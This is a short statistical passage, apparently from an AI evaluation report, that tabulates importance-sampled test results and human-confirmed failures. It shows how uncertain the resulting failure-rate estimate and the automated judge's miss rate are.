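| Sampling probabilities | 5.37% for passed prompts and 0.77% for rejected ones |
| Tests | 2,685 passed prompts and 7,315 rejected ones |
| Failures that people confirmed | 39 among passed prompts and 2 among rejected ones |
| Largest weight | 130 |
| Judge's false alarms | 10, all removed after human review |
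| Judge's misses | None in 500 unflagged responses, chosen to represent the pool, that people read |

A reader can use these figures to recalculate the estimate and see how much it depends on the two failures found among the rejected prompts. The passed prompts contribute 39 × 18.6 failures and the rejected ones 2 × 130, which gives about 986 failures, or 0.099%. Finding two failures in 7,315 tests is compatible with about 30 to 940 failures in the rejected set, and one wrong verdict in those tests would change the estimate by 13%.

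The check for missed failures leaves even more room for error. If it finds no misses in 500 responses, the judge could still be overlooking failures in up to 0.6% of all responses by the 3/ε rule, which is six times the reported rate.
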